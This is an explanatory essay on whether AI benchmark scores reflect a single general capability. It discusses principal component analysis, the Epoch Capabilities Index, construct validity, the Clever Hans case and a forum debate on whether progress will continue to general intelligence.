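A standardised score is how many standard deviations a score is above or below the test's average. In maths, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 20, so Model C's score of 70 becomes 1.00. Standardising stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating the result.

The correlation is 0.87 between maths and knowledge, 0.87 between knowledge and coding, and 0.50 between maths and coding. Let R be the 3-by-3 table of these correlations, with 1 for each test's correlation with itself. The weights v of the first component satisfy

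R v = λ v,

where λ is the largest number for which the equation has a non-zero solution, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.55, 0.63 and 0.55, and λ is 2.5, which is also the variance of the weighted sum. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the total is 3, and the first component accounts for 2.5/3, or 83 per cent of it.

Models B and C have the same score on this component, although B is 20 points better at coding and C is 20 points better at maths. That difference makes up the other 17 per cent. The result also depends heavily on Model A. Without it, B and C tie on knowledge, and the model that is better at maths is worse at coding. If A were just an older model, the general factor would mostly reflect progress since its release.

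Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation that tests share from the variation peculiar to each test, including measurement error.

### One dimension explains much of the variation

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) was an early analysis of language models on this scale. It covered 77 models and eight tests of general knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first principal component of their scores accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 per cent. Within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

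Using the components and results from models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tests, in which a model carries out a task over several steps. The components are therefore more than an average of existing scores, since they can predict a stronger model's results on a different kind of test.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has found a similar pattern with newer tests. The median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two tests of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. (Epoch AI's account of its method swaps the last two figures, but its summary supports the order given here.) A model's rank on a coding test is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank on a maths test.

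Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to scores on tests created since 2023. The first component accounts for about half the variation, and all its weights are positive. The second is only borderline distinguishable from noise. It has positive weights for tasks that involve operating a computer or acting as an agent, and negative weights for video, visual physics and very hard maths. The title calls it "Claudiness" because several versions of Anthropic's Claude score highest on it.

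The first component's share was nearly 80 per cent in the study by Ruan and colleagues and about half in Epoch AI's, but the two figures are not directly comparable because each depends on which models and tests the researchers included, how far apart the models' release dates were, and how the researchers treated missing scores. Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

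### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Missing scores are a serious problem for long-term comparisons. Developers stop running old tests once models reach saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them, and nobody runs the hardest new tests on models from 2020. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models and tests on a single scale. For model m and test b, the predicted score is

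score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 1.5 has a predicted score of 50 per cent. Capabilities of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 give 73, 88 and 95 per cent, so equal steps in capability add fewer points as scores approach 100 per cent.

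Researchers can use the formula to compare two models that were never run on the same test. If an old model was run only on an easy test and a new one only on a hard test, the results of a third model run on both show how much harder the hard test is. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach with regularly updated data. Epoch AI now combines 41 tests. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and requires at least four results before it gives a model a score. The current version estimates the test parameters with a Bayesian method, which also shows how uncertain the values are. (Google DeepMind funded the original paper, and two of its five authors work there, but the index belongs to Epoch.)

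One number summarises the data fairly well. The formula accounted for an average of 81 per cent of the variation on tests with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on tests with more than 25. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to these same scores, so the figures do not measure how well it predicts new ones.

A better check uses a measure from outside the data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes at a given rate, such as half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for the 18 individual tests with enough data was 0.62. The coding test SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average. Many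 of these comparisons involve only a few models, but they support the idea that combining tests removes some of the peculiarities of each.

Equal steps on the index are not necessarily equal gains in ability, because a different scale can fit the scores equally well. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. If we replace every C and D with its exponential and adjust the formula to match, the predicted scores stay the same, but steady progress looks like accelerating progress. The index can rank models, but the finding by Ho and colleagues that the speed of progress nearly doubled in 2024 depends partly on their choice of scale.

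Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* presents separate versions of Epoch's general capabilities index for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a maths value of 160 and a general value of 155 is better at maths than its other results would suggest. But Epoch scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so these values can't be used to tell whether maths has improved faster than programming.

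### Why the scores might rise together

Newer models are better at almost everything, which is enough to produce a general factor. Krakauer tried to remove this effect from the scores of 19 models on five tests, covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. In the original scores, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. He then fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and analysed only how far each model lay above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77 per cent, so release date explains part of the pattern but probably not most of it.

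Krakauer also argues that the general factor weakened as developers began to specialise. When he analysed successive periods separately, its share on four tests was 92, 80 and then 64 per cent. The last figure comes from only four models, and unrelated random scores for four models on four tests would give a share of around 60 per cent. When he instead added the models one by one to a single growing sample, the share stayed above 90 per cent. The "fall" in his title is therefore poorly supported, and he calls his results provisional.

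After removing the first component, he found that the remaining correlations between tests were mostly negative and averaged −0.24. He takes this as a sign that the general factor had masked specialised abilities. But with five tests of nearly equal weight, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated, such as competition maths with graduate-level science and school maths with programming, are more informative.

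Scores on separate tasks can rise together because larger models tend to do better on every test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between scores on 19 reasoning tasks. Subtracting the score expected from each model's number of parameters (its adjustable internal values) lowered this to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement. The remaining correlation may still reflect scale, because two models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of data.

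In an ordinary factor analysis of these tasks, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation. Kearns regards that factor as largely a stand-in for model size and proposes an analysis that includes size explicitly and puts the scores on a logistic scale. This produces two large factors, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent. However, using the logistic scale without the size term gives almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent, so whether there seem to be one or two large factors can depend on how the researcher scales the scores.

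Developers may also improve many abilities separately at about the same time. Expensive laptops tend to have faster processors, more memory and sharper screens than cheap ones because manufacturers spend more on each of these features. A principal component analysis of laptops would find a strong general factor, even though adding memory to a laptop doesn't improve its screen. AI developers know which tests their customers and competitors look at, and can collect training data for all of them. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular tests, which would make its index too high for some models.

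Finally, the tests may leave out things that models do badly. Principal component analysis uses only differences between models, so adding a test on which every model scores zero would not change the general factor. Learning from repeated experience may be one such omission. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports on a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, Epoch saw little evidence that they learned from their mistakes.

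The choice of tests can also make models look worse than they are. Epoch suspects that tests on which leading models do badly attract more attention, as the ARC-AGI tests did. A collection of popular tests is therefore a biased sample of what models can do, and may overstate or understate their abilities.

### One ability or many

Even a perfect general factor across models would not show how abilities are organised inside any one of them. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that overlapping sets of separate abilities can also produce a general factor. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests share 36 skills on average, which gives a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first principal component would account for (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10, or 64 per cent, of the variation, although no general ability exists.

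Epoch describes the two possibilities for AI as a "deep" and a "contingent" world, which would produce much the same test scores. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, each ability needs its own work, and developers do it because customers want models that can do many things.

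Epoch AI treats the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and agent tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, although training on that data might carry over well to other tasks.

Experiments that change a model's training can separate these possibilities better than correlations can. If training on programming alone also improved a model's medical reasoning, that would support the deep view. The earlier experiments give mixed results. Training Olmo on duplicates of problems from one programming test improved its score on another, but a CLIP model trained only on photographs remained poor at recognising drawings. Both experiments involve closely related tasks, so neither shows whether gains in a large current model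 transfer to distant ones.

High scores on many tests can also come from a single ability that the tests were not meant to measure. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, answered questions about arithmetic, clocks, playing cards and composers by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had one very general skill, noticing from people's expressions when to stop tapping, and it let him succeed in so many subjects that he appeared to have general intelligence.

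### What the tests measure

The horse is an example of a problem with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of language-model tests, explains how researchers can assess it:

- Face validity is whether a test looks like a reasonable measure of the ability.
- Content validity is whether its tasks cover all the important parts of the ability.
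- Convergent validity is whether its scores agree with those of tests for similar abilities.
- Discriminant validity is whether they agree less with tests for different abilities.
- Criterion validity is whether they go with an outcome that the test should predict, such as success at a job.

In Epoch's data, the median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind is good evidence of convergent validity, but the median of 0.68 between tests of different kinds is weak evidence of discriminant validity. If a maths test ranks models in almost the same order as a coding test, the ranking gives little reason to think the test measures mathematical ability in particular. We would expect this result if models had a general ability, but also if all the scores reflected model size or the effort that developers put into tests.

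A test that measures a general ability in people may not measure it in machines. Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on most of a set of analogy tests. In one problem, the task was to change "pqrs" in the same way that "abc" changes to "abd". Mitchell and Martha Lewis then gave people and GPT models the same kind of problem with a rearranged alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the models did much worse. High scores on the original test had predicted flexible reasoning in people but not in those models, which are now several generations old.

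Mitchell also argues that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a model can do in the real world. The predictions by Ruan's and Ho's teams are evidence against a broad version of this claim, since scores on some tests did predict results on quite different ones. But the predicted results also came from set tasks with definite goals, so they don't show how well the scores predict success at ordinary work.

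### Scores and real work

Automatic tests can check that a program gives the right output. But the people who maintain the program also have to understand new code, fit it to the rest of the system and change it later, so they may reject code that passes every test. If most rejections are for reasons the tests do not measure, a model could raise its test score from 60 to 90 per cent while the share of its code that maintainers accept hardly changes.

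Ho and colleagues accept that many of the tests behind their index lack realism and that the tests cover only part of economically useful work. Test conditions can also differ from those in actual use, for example in the instructions, the surrounding software and the computing power available to the model. These differences could make a score too high or too low. One model's score was too low because the standard ARC-AGI-3 software discarded its reasoning between moves.

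Success in a job can also depend on a person's or model's weakest ability, while a general factor is closer to an average. A model that writes excellent reports but cannot learn from past mistakes may be of little use in a role that requires both. The model's index would not reveal this problem if the tests do not cover learning over time. But an employer might pair the model with people who make up for its weakness, so one missing ability need not cancel the economic value of the rest.

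*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) recommends that researchers ask how generally and reliably a model performs instead of whether it is intelligent. This avoids some disputes about the meaning of intelligence, but researchers still have to choose tasks, because a claim that a model performs "generally" depends on the range of tasks tested.

### What the gains are evidence for

Besides the correlations between tests, the breadth of language models' gains is evidence for a general ability. These models learned from fairly unselected web text and went on to overtake specialised systems on many language tasks, whereas AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Such broad gains from one kind of training would be hard to explain if every ability had required separate work. The predictions of results on new tests also support a general ability, as does the fact that the first component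 remained after Krakauer removed the effect of release dates.

In the forum debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi and Abram discussed whether such gains are likely to continue to general intelligence. Abram argued that they might. He described GPT-1 as writing at about the level of an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 as close to an undergraduate in every subject. He first thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Tsvi replied that it would not be odd, because models learn mostly from human writing. Abram accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

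His remaining argument relies on developers' record of changing their methods. Training on human ratings let models improve beyond imitation, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Training on problems with checkable answers then reduced some of the dependence on human judgement. Developers can try again after each failure, so they do not have to foresee every shortcoming. They also would not have to fix every shortcoming themselves if models became good enough at AI research to help.

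Tsvi thinks the inference from past gains to future ones leaves out a premise. Models have mastered many tasks, but that does not show that the same methods will succeed on truly novel ones. This objection is close to Dreyfus's complaint about the first-step fallacy. Tsvi thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long search and most of which people do not yet have.

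His most persuasive point is that a person who knew everything a language model knows could presumably combine that knowledge in ways that models do not. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person who has read far less, and Chollet's measure takes experience into account for the same reason. Abram agrees that models showed this weakness, but thinks it may shrink as models grow. He points to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models to roughly GPT-2's level on about as much text as a person encounters.

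Some of the evidence in this debate is old. Abram reported that models explained textbook mathematics well but made basic errors when he asked them to apply it in a new way, and he had not tried the same discussions with reasoning models. Models have since become much better at mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median person. Tsvi's claim that models do badly on novel tasks is therefore weaker than it was, at least for tasks with clear goals. His comparison with a person who knew as much as a model is harder to test because no such person exists.

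The contingent view is also compatible with rapid and broad progress. Epoch doubts that there is a limit in principle to how many kinds of task developers can add to the training data. But if little carries over from one task to another, developers will need more money, data and computing power for each improvement, and progress will continue only as long as they have them. A model built this way could do well on nearly every task it was trained on and still fail on a new one.
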